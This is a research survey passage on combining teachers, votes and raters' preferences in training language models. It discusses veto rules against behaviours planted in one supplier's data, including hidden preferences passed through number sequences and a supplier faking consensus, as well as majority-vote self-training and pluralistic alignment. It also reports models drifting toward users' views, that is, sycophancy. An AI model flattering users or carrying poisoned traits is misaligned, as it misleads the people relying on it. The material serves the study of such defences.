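### Diluting a change and vetoing it

Suppose two teachers started from the same model and must choose between the words X and Y. The first gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y 0.2, while the second gives X 0.1 and Y 0.9. The table shows the result for X before and after rescaling the two words' scores to add up to one.

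| Rule | Score of X | Probability of X after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.33 |

If the original model also gave X a probability of 0.1, the first teacher's training raised it eightfold and the second's left it unchanged. Both means keep part of that increase, while the minimum keeps X's score at 0.1, so the second teacher's low probability is enough to block the increase.

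Rescaling can undo the second teacher's veto of X, because the first teacher can veto Y. If the first teacher gave X 0.99 and Y 0.01, the minimum scores would be 0.1 for X and 0.01 for Y. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would give X a probability of 91%, higher than under either mean.

A second rule from Narang and colleagues, the base-relative minimum, avoids this. If every teacher raised a word's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase, and if every teacher lowered it, the rule applies the smallest decrease. Otherwise it restores the original model's probability. In both versions of the example, X returns to its original probability of 0.1.

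Developers might instead train a student on all the data and penalise it for moving away from any teacher. Narang and colleagues prove that this penalty alone leads to the teachers' arithmetic or geometric mean, depending on the direction in which developers measure the distance. The penalty therefore dilutes a change found in only one teacher but does not remove it.

### One teacher for each data source

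Narang and colleagues used these rules in a method called multi-source consensus distillation. It suits a developer who gets data for one task from several suppliers, and it assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each supplier's data. These teachers then jointly write new responses to the suppliers' prompts, with one of the rules combining their predictions at every word. The developer trains a fresh copy of the base model on the new responses. This student inherits none of the teachers' weight changes and needs no more compute to run than a single model.

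In the simplest test, two teachers learned to end every response with a joke, but one also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained on text generated with the minimum rule ended 301 of 320 responses with a joke and never used either prefix.

In the next test, the unwanted behaviour was a preference for pandas or eagles, hidden in the teachers' training data. The teachers acquired it from number sequences that never mentioned an animal but were written by a model with that preference. A student trained with the base-relative rule kept the joke in 86% of responses, but its preference for the two animals exceeded the base model's by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

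The most practical test used four teachers that all learned to identify the purpose of a user's request. Three also learned from harmful medical advice, and the fourth from sound advice. The three harmful teachers each gave bad advice in 39 to 46 of 80 responses, while the student trained with the base-relative rule did so in 2. The student identified the purpose of requests 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model.

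Simpler ways of combining the sources kept the skill equally well but also kept much more of the harm. A model trained on the pooled data gave 34 bad responses out of 80. A model made by averaging the teachers' adapters (the small sets of added weights that hold their fine-tuning) gave 29.

These results come from favourable conditions. The three harmful teachers learned from the same data with different random seeds, so they were not independent suppliers. In another test, with five harmful teachers out of six, 5 of 320 responses generated with the base-relative rule contained bad medical advice, compared with 12 from its student. The student also told the joke less often, in 203 responses instead of 251. Other details of the two evaluations differed, so training the student may not explain the whole gap. The student's 12 bad responses were still well below the 28 from pooled data and the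 43 from averaged adapters.

### The price of unanimity

A veto blocks any behavior that one teacher lacks, whether it is a harmful habit or a useful skill. When Narang and colleagues removed the jokes from one of four suppliers' data, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 responses.

They then tried a quorum rule, which accepts anything that at least a set number of sources support. With a quorum of three, each word's score is the third-highest probability the teachers give it. If four teachers give a word 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.01, its score is 0.6, whereas taking the minimum would give 0.01. The quorum restored the joke in 104 of 128 responses and still blocked all the prefixes. After a student was trained on the quorum's text, the joke appeared in 115 of its responses.

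Teachers can also fail to agree because they word the same thing differently. When one teacher introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum kept a joke in only 5 of 128 responses. Narang and colleagues raised this to 111 by having each teacher propose a few short continuations and letting those with similar meanings support each other. The same problem could affect refusals if one teacher begins with "I can't" and another with "Sorry".

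A quorum of three keeps a skill even if one of the four teachers lacks it. It discards a skill that only one teacher has, so if just one of the four models has learned to refuse a certain dangerous request, that refusal is lost in the same way as the "Eagle:" prefix.

Harmful behavior can also pass the quorum. Narang and colleagues varied how many of the four teachers were trained on harmful medical advice and counted the bad responses out of 80.

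| Method | One harmful teacher | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Averaged adapters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |

A small calculation reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose each sound teacher gives a safe word 0.9 and a harmful word 0.1, and each harmful teacher does the reverse. With one harmful teacher, the minimum scores both words at 0.1, because that teacher's low score for the safe word is the one that counts. After rescaling, the harmful word has a 50% chance. The quorum drops the lowest score for each word, so the harmful word has a 10% chance. With two harmful teachers, the harmful word has a 50% chance under both rules. With three, its chance is still 50% under the minimum but rises to 90% under the quorum.

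The base-relative rule gives 10% throughout if the base model behaved like the sound teachers. In the experiment it did, giving 1 bad response in 80. If the base model had shared the fault, restoring its predictions would have brought the fault back.

None of these rules can detect whether what the teachers agree on is right. Narang and colleagues note that unwanted behaviour survives if enough sources teach it, and that one person posing as several suppliers could create the agreement on purpose. To set the quorum well, a developer has to know roughly how many sources share the worst fault, but usually nobody knows this.

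### When the majority answer becomes the label

A developer can also take a consensus among many samples from a single model. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers an unlabelled question many times, often 32 or 64. Its most common answer becomes the label, even if fewer than half the samples gave it. Training rewards the samples that match the label, and the process repeats with the updated model.

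This often works well. In one set of tests on competition mathematics, it raised the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B from 19.3% to 57.6%. But it causes problems on questions where the most common answer is wrong.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The vote may miss the model's most likely answer by chance, or that answer may be wrong. Taking more samples fixes only the first problem. In the second case, it makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote, as the Condorcet jury theorem implies. The mistake can't be detected from the samples alone, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

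When the majority answer is wrong, training on it makes it more common. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer 40% and other answers 10%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. After five rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 97% of the time and the correct one 2.4%. A batch of 64 samples will then contain only one or two correct answers on average, and training gives them no reward.

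The usual training algorithm can add to the problem when agreement is weak. It subtracts the average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction f of the samples match the label and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, each matching sample receives a push of

(1 − f) / √(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f) / f)

This is 0.33 when 90% of samples agree and 3 when 10% do. Yan, Liang and colleagues point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) that a few samples behind a doubtful label can therefore have an outsized influence on training.

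*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through the training of three small models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch, and they got worse at 21.6% that they could solve at first.

The damage varied widely between models. On one mathematics benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B got worse at 53.8% of problems, and Qwen3-4B at 0.8%. Llama's losses weren't visible in its average accuracy on that benchmark, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Its gains on other problems must have outweighed the losses, many of which were probably partial.

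On problems where Llama ended up worse or was always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the final third of training. Lin and colleagues found that such problems rarely recovered. *TRUER* (2026) also finds that, after this kind of training, a correct answer is often among 32 samples but loses the vote.

### Attempts to correct the vote

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) favours answers that remain common after the model is trained against its first responses. The model first answers a question 16 times. A temporary copy then takes one training step that makes those responses less likely, and answers 16 more times. If an answer's shares of the two batches are a and b, its score is their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), and the highest-scoring answer becomes the label. Suppose a wrong answer falls from 50% of the first batch to 10% of the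 second, while the correct answer has 30% of both. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the correct one 0.30, so the correct answer becomes the label even though it was less common in the first batch.

Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Dual consensus | True answers |
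|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

The gain over majority voting was large for Llama and about a point or less for the other models. Little of it may come from the new voting rule, because when Du and colleagues restored ordinary majority voting and kept the rest of the method, the largest model's average on five benchmarks fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. They acknowledge that the method fails when both batches favour the same wrong answer, which is likely when the error is deeply ingrained.

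Yan and colleagues' method accepts the most common answer as the label only if at least 37.5% of samples support it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise it rewards no answer. In either case it penalises answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty. The uncertainty condition is meant to spare correct answers that few samples reach.

With 32 samples per question, abstention raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 33.1% under majority voting to 34.7%. Accuracy rose from 2.6% to 8.4% on the hardest benchmark but fell from 31.6% to 29.5% on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems. Yan and colleagues think that this model lacked physics knowledge and wrote equivalent answers in different forms, so the votes were spread across different answers and the method abstained too often. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics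 model, the average rose from 41.6% to 49.3%, but about 70% of that gain came from Minerva, where majority training had collapsed.

Abstention protects against weak majorities only. A wrong answer with 80% of the samples passes both thresholds.

While the most common answer to a question keeps changing, Lin and colleagues' method gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples. A correct answer that only one sample in ten reaches still gets no reward. The method also weakens updates on unstable labels and skips some updates once a previously disputed answer has become dominant. Compared with ordinary majority training, the three changes together raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

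Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, treat minority solutions in the opposite way. They show a frozen copy of the model one solution that reached the majority answer, then train the model, which doesn't see that solution, to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. A second term, the minority-trajectory contrast, discourages minority solutions from becoming more likely than they were before training.

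On five mathematics competitions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0% before training, 52.7% after training with ordinary majority rewards, 53.7% with the consensus term alone, and 54.6% with both the consensus and contrast terms. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding the contrast term raised the average by either 0.8 or 1.8 points, depending on which of the paper's two averages for the consensus term alone is used.

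When the majority is wrong, this contrast may make the correct solution less likely. Guo and colleagues limit the risk by giving the term a small weight. They also used the true answers to remove every question with a wrong majority, and found that final accuracy barely changed, from 53.7% to 53.9% for the larger model. On one benchmark, however, accuracy stayed steady with this filter but fell late in training without it, though the contrast made the fall more gradual.

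The corrections look less impressive when one study compares several of them. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained and tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 83 competition problems. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 70.3% with majority rewards, 71.0% with abstention and 70.5% with the method of Lin and colleagues. Their own method, which also shows a majority solution to a frozen copy of the model, reached 76.5%. It trains on every sample, and leaving out those that disagreed with the majority lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. These samples helped by showing the model where it had departed from the majority's reasoning, so the method uses disagreement only as something to correct.

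Gkountouras and colleagues also measured how the effect depended on the majority the model started with, across 1,493 cases from several models and benchmarks.

| Majority answer before training | Cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with under half the samples | 239 | +21.5 |
| Correct, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, with under half | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 |

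Training on a consensus helps on average here because confident but wrong majorities occurred in under 3% of cases. That rate comes from mathematics and science questions on which these models were already fairly good, so it is weak evidence about rare dangers that most of a model's samples would fail to recognise.

*CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) supplements answer counts with measures of how similar the samples' reasoning is and how confident the model was, and derives a threshold for when a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group. Across seven models, this method raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. The correct minority still needs a distinguishing feature, such as more coherent or more confident reasoning.

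### Lost variety and lost viewpoints

Training on the majority answer can improve a model's first attempt while narrowing the range of its attempts. Yan and colleagues trained a model on one set of competition problems and tested it on another. The share of single answers that were correct rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 samples fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. With abstention, the latter share fell only to 60.2%.

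This loss isn't inevitable. After training with Gkountouras and colleagues' method, the share of competition problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples rose from 85.5% to 90.4%. However, they tested on the same problems they had trained on, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Variety of opinion also differs from variety of solutions, because a majority answer to a mathematics problem can be checked against the correct one, while many questions about values have no correct answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split among three other policies. If a model's samples matched the survey, the majority vote would label the minimum wage as correct. With the odds doubling each round as before, five rounds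 would raise its share of the model's answers to over 97%, though nobody had shown the other policies to be worse.

Researchers do not appear to have measured this effect in students trained on a consensus. The closest evidence comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which studied models trained on multiple-choice answers that all favored one side. As training went on, the models increasingly defaulted to that side, including on new topics and in free-form answers. They also became worse at expressing other perspectives when explicitly told to, so users may not be able to recover a lost viewpoint just by asking for it.

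## What the alternatives to averaging preserve, and what they cost

Users may not be able to recover a viewpoint that training has removed, so developers who want to keep minority views have to act before or during training. They can collect more information from raters, represent disagreement in the reward model, or change the rule that turns preferences into behaviour. The second and third options are limited by what developers collect from raters.

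### Asking raters for more

Suppose a developer shows each rater a formal and a casual reply, and half choose the formal one. The raters may all be indifferent and have chosen at random, or half may strongly prefer formal replies and half casual ones. Adding more raters would not distinguish these cases, because both produce a 50–50 split. Showing the same raters a second pair of formal and casual replies would, because raters with strong preferences would tend to choose the same style again.

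| Population | Chose formal twice | One of each | Chose casual twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Even split between strong opposites | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The second answer shows whether the first reflected a lasting preference. The developer needs a rater identifier to link the two answers, but it can be a random code. Consistency is only a rough guide to how strong a preference is, since someone with a slight but settled preference for formal replies would also choose them twice.

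*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the weights differ from person to person. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how widely utilities spread around that average. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and so is one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong. One plain comparison per person can't recover the distribution because two people with exactly opposite weights always cast opposite votes. A population made up of such pairs therefore splits 50–50 on every question, whichever features the pairs disagree about.

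Their result about averages is compatible with the earlier proof that votes cannot reveal mean utility because it relies on two strong assumptions. These are that the developer can ask about any trade-off between features, and that everyone's squared weights add up to the same total. The second assumption fixes in advance how one person's utility compares with another's.

Raters may also have no preference that a forced choice can record. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split 50–50: people who waver between the two responses, people with fixed and opposite preferences, and people who would decline to choose if they could. Repeating questions identifies the fixed disagreement, and a "no preference" option identifies the people who would decline. In simulations built to match their theorems, a developer needed both methods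 to decide reliably whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the response or ask a better question.

Collecting this information costs money. If 100 people each answer a question twice, the estimate of fixed disagreement on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so in practice developers would have to pool the results for similar questions.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response is less demanding. HelpSteer2-Preference tested Bradley–Terry training that gives strong preferences more weight, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). In the grant example, suppose the 80% of students who lose a little mark their preference as 1 out of 3, and the 20% who gain a lot mark theirs as 3. The weighted votes are then 0.8 to 0.6, so the reward model still favours leaving the information out, but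 the reward margin falls from 1.4 to 0.29. The scale reduces a tenfold difference in utility to a threefold one, and marks in the true ratio of 10 to 1 would have reversed the result.

### Keeping the disagreement in the model

The simplest way to represent disagreement is to train on soft labels. If 80% of raters prefer response A, the training target is 0.8 instead of the majority label of 1. This requires several raters per pair but no rater identifiers. With a target of 0.8, a flexible Bradley–Terry model sets the score gap between the two responses at 1.4, while a target of 1 would push the gap as high as training allows. But the same gap of 1.4 could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A or that a fifth of people firmly reject it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the individual votes, which carry the same information as soft labels, and the models' scores still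 did not reveal disagreement.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to predict how a particular rater would label a text, given the rater's identity and demographic traits. The developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them from the group a comment discusses. The system fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. When practitioners chose juries for moderating comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The jury still averages its members' views, but the developer has to state whose views count. The method needs many labels from each identified rater, and its predictions can be wrong about the people it is meant to represent.

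*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If three functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last scores B higher, the set represents an 80–20 split. Distributional preference learning also represents disagreement, but as a spread of scores for each response. In a pairwise calibrated set, each function ranks all the responses, so a developer can train a separate policy on each function.

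Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. If the developer could draw k raters at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share who prefer A. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points.

Real raters' reward functions are unknown, so Halpern and colleagues build the set in steps. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each addition. On four datasets, two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side could, and the gains tapered off at about six models. That baseline is weak, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict an 80–20 split. The set's advantage is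 that it gives the developer several policies instead of one.

The method needs no rater identifiers, but the reward functions may not correspond to real groups. If two questions both split 50–50, the same people may have sided together on both, or the sides may have been made up differently, and the shares are the same either way. The set of functions also doesn't capture how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions with little loss of calibration. This guards against dangerous functions but, like a quorum rule, could also discard the views of a small group that disagrees with most people about most things.

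### One policy for everyone

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a single policy to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

maximise over policies: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL

This method first has to identify groups of raters. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. At each step of policy training, it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains on that group's reward model. The method needs rater identifiers, several comparisons per rater, and a guess at the number of groups.

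In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with opposed preferences. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with only 42% accuracy when the other group was ten times as large. A policy trained on that model's scores beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preference and 45% of those judged by the minority's. A policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%, respectively.

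This comparison favours the new method because its reward models learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. A single reward model trained on equal groups gave 56% and 52%. The test also used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The method still averages within each group. It also compares groups by their average scores over many responses, rather than taking the lowest of several reward models' scores for each response, so a group that does well overall can still get a terrible answer. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, the zero point the developer chooses for each group can determine which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

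*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adjusts the groups' weights gradually instead of training on one group at a time. It keeps a running average h of each group's reward, between 0 and 1, and sets the group's weight in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1). Two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 12% and 88%. A formula close to a weighted average then combines the groups' scores. In tests on survey questions, this improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% over plain averaging, and in most cases kept overall results higher than training on the minimum.

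The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and another model's predictions were used in place of the groups' real answers. The method also returns to a plain average once the groups' scores are nearly equal, which by its formula includes two groups that score 0.75 and 0.65 on every question.

Nash learning from human feedback dispenses with scores. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses a random rater would prefer, then trains the policy against opponents drawn from its own earlier versions. The goal is a policy that no rival beats on average:

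maximise over policies π: the lowest value, over rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

When nothing limits how far the policy can move, the result is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in an average head-to-head vote. In the earlier colours example, blue beats both red and green, so it gets a probability of 1 whether or not green is available. The lottery mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which three people rank the colours red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so each colour gets a probability of one third.

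Nash learning needs only anonymous comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves at least about a fifth of the best possible average utility when raters are fairly consistent (k = 10). Unlike the guarantee for standard training, this holds however tightly the developer limits how far the policy can move. But Nash learning still pools everyone's votes and ignores how much people care, so a response that 51% of people prefer to every alternative gets all the probability.

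### Different answers for different people

Personalised rewards let the same response score differently for different users. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that learn a few shared reward functions and give each user a personal mixture of them:

reward for this user = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

The developer estimates the weights w from a handful of that user's choices. Suppose 20% of users belong to a minority, and people choose in line with their group's taste 90% of the time. A new user then has a 20% chance of belonging to the minority, which rises to 69% after one minority-style choice and 95% after two. If one user in a thousand belonged to the minority, two such choices would raise the chance to only 7.5%, and the system would still treat the user as typical. Personalisation therefore starts from the average and moves away from it slowly for people with rare tastes.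 It also cannot express a taste that none of the shared functions captures.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a guarantee for groups instead of individuals. The developer lists the groups in advance, and one user may belong to several. Training a separate policy for each combination of memberships would quickly become impractical, since ten groups can form 1,024 combinations. Instead, the paper's algorithm, GLHF, keeps a distribution over responses for each group and combines the distributions of the groups a user belongs to. After the user makes a single comparison, it updates those groups' distributions.

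With enough comparisons, no fixed distribution of responses beats the resulting policy by much in any listed group's average vote. Each group then gets the guarantee on utility that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group got roughly 93% of the utility its best single distribution would have given it, instead of 78%. The algorithm still averages within each group, so if group membership doesn't predict people's preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

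Rewarded soups, which Ramé and other colleagues introduced in 2023, leave the choice of trade-off to the user. The developer trains one model per objective from the same starting point, and mixes their weights on request:

mixed model = λ × (weights for objective 1) + (1 − λ) × (weights for objective 2)

In the experiments, the mixtures came close to the results of training a new model for each trade-off. With three objectives weighted in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible trade-offs, but the developer trains only three models. The method needs a reward for each objective, but it doesn't need rater identifiers if users set λ themselves.

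But it still averages weights, so a user who moved a slider from "safe" towards "creative" might abruptly lose a safeguard, as happened in the halfway merges with a base model. Merging methods that protect safety can weaken other skills.

### Five rules for one population

Suppose 80% of users like long answers and 20% like short ones. Each user values their preferred length at 1, the opposite at 0, and a medium length at 0.6.

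| Rule | Answers given | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | All long | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sampling by share of raters | 80% long, 20% short | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Worst-off group | All medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalised, groups known | Each user's favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Personalised, one user in ten misjudged | Mostly favourites | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

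The maximal lottery gives the minority nothing, although its average is the highest that any single fixed answer can reach. The worst-off rule gives the minority as much as a shared policy can without leaving the majority worse off than the minority, but it ignores group size. If the minority shrank to 1%, each of the other 99% would still lose 0.4 so that the minority could get 0.6. If there were no medium answer, the rule would give long and short answers equally often, and both groups would average 0.5.

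The worst-off rule can also fail the people it is supposed to help. In the grant example, if every group starts at zero, the worst-off group gets −1 when the assistant shows the information and 0 when it doesn't. Under this rule, as under the maximal lottery, the assistant therefore leaves the information out. It would include the information only if the developer counted low-income students as worse off to begin with. A personalised assistant that showed the information only to the students who need it would produce an average gain of 2 units, compared with 1.2 from showing it to everyone.

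### Personal preferences and a common floor

Personalisation does best in both examples because it gives users what they want without making anyone else worse off. In the June 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea argues that developers should make personalisation the aim of alignment. Training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may resemble nobody, and the problem grows with the number of ways in which people differ. If 70% of people share the majority's taste on each of five unrelated matters, only 17% share it on all five. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Gârbacea also accepts universal safety limits and considers filter bubbles and manipulation real but manageable risks.

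Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, start from those limits. They argue that people often reward answers that flatter them or confirm their mistakes, so neither pooled nor personal preferences are a safe target. They propose that developers instead aim for competence, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference may override. Within these limits, a model can adapt its language, manner and handling of legitimate trade-offs. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial. If no useful answer satisfies the limits, it should refuse.

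Both positions allow personalisation within limits, but they disagree mostly about where to set those limits. Gârbacea counts a liking for confident assertions as a legitimate personal preference. Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty requires a model's stated confidence to match its internal probabilities. If a model assigns a diagnosis a 60% probability, they would let it use gentler or plainer words for a particular patient, but not sound certain because the patient likes certainty.

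The case for a floor is strongest on questions with factual answers. The fatal drug dose is dangerous to every user, so no user's preferences should make it acceptable. But developers still have to identify which answers breach the floor. Here, they need a pharmacist to recognise the dose and a rule under which the pharmacist's warning counts.

Neither approach fully settles cases where one person's preferences affect another. If a user enjoys jokes about an ethnic group, a model that adapts to the user does nothing for the people the jokes demean. The floor need not exclude such jokes either, since they may be lawful and make no factual claim. Somebody must still decide how to weigh the views of the people affected, which is again a problem of combining preferences.

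### Privacy, small groups and the designer's choices

Critics object that tracking who disagrees means keeping data about people. The amount depends on the method. Soft labels, pairwise calibration and Nash learning work with anonymous votes. Asking each person two questions requires linking their answers but not recording their name. MaxMin-RLHF needs a longer history for each rater, and jury learning also uses demographic traits. Personalised rewards and GLHF also need information about users after deployment.

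Srewa and colleagues reduce the exposure by having each group keep its raw preference data and share only its scores for the model's responses. These scores still reveal what the group thinks and could be sensitive if the group is small.

Small groups also supply little data. GLHF's guarantee depends on the expected number of comparisons from a group's members, so the whole dataset must be ten times as large for a group that makes up 2% of users as for one that makes up 20%. Out of 10,000 comparisons, about 200 would come from the smaller group. Even if all 200 concerned the same pair of responses, the estimate of the group's vote would have a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Developers can recruit extra raters from small groups and correct for the oversampling when they calculate overall averages, but only for groups they have thought of.

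One objection is that whoever chooses the groups decides whose disagreement counts. The evidence on raters supports this concern. Demographic traits explained only about 1% of the variation in the DIVE image ratings, so a guarantee for women or for young people may do little for a particular woman or young person. MaxMin-RLHF finds groups from people's choices instead, but the designer still sets the number of groups, and with only two, people with a third viewpoint have to be placed in one of them. Pairwise calibration avoids naming groups, but leaves unclear whom its reward functions represent. GLHF lets a developer add many overlapping groups, because the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the developer is unlikely to list people who share a rare piece of knowledge, such as the danger of a drug combination, as a group.

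### Flattery and chance

A model that learns what each user likes may learn to agree with each user. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that such a system can look diverse overall while no user ever meets a different view. If 80% of users hold one opinion and 20% the opposite, a model that agrees with every user reproduces the 80–20 split exactly. In a small test on disputed questions, the older models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons.

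Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of a view, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change position in response to reasons instead of pressure. Developers can also restrict what personalisation may change. They could ask a model the same factual question under opposite user profiles and check that only the wording and level of detail differ. This is harder for questions of value, where choosing which considerations to mention is part of the answer.

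Rules that sample from several responses or policies have a different problem, because two people can ask the same question and get different advice by luck. In the example of long and short answers, sampling in proportion to each group's share of raters gives the minority an average utility of 0.2, but each member gets either 1 or 0 each time. This hardly matters for story ideas, and Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for such creative work. For advice, they suggest showing several views side by side or letting the user choose a policy. Maximal lotteries have the problem less often, since they give a single answer whenever one response beats all the others.

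Choosing a policy at random is hardest to defend when some answers are dangerous. If a policy with 1% of the weight recommends fatal doses, sampling will select it for about 10,000 of every million requests. The developer therefore has to test each policy separately before adding it to the mixture, because about 99% of the answers in a test of the whole mixture would come from the other policies.
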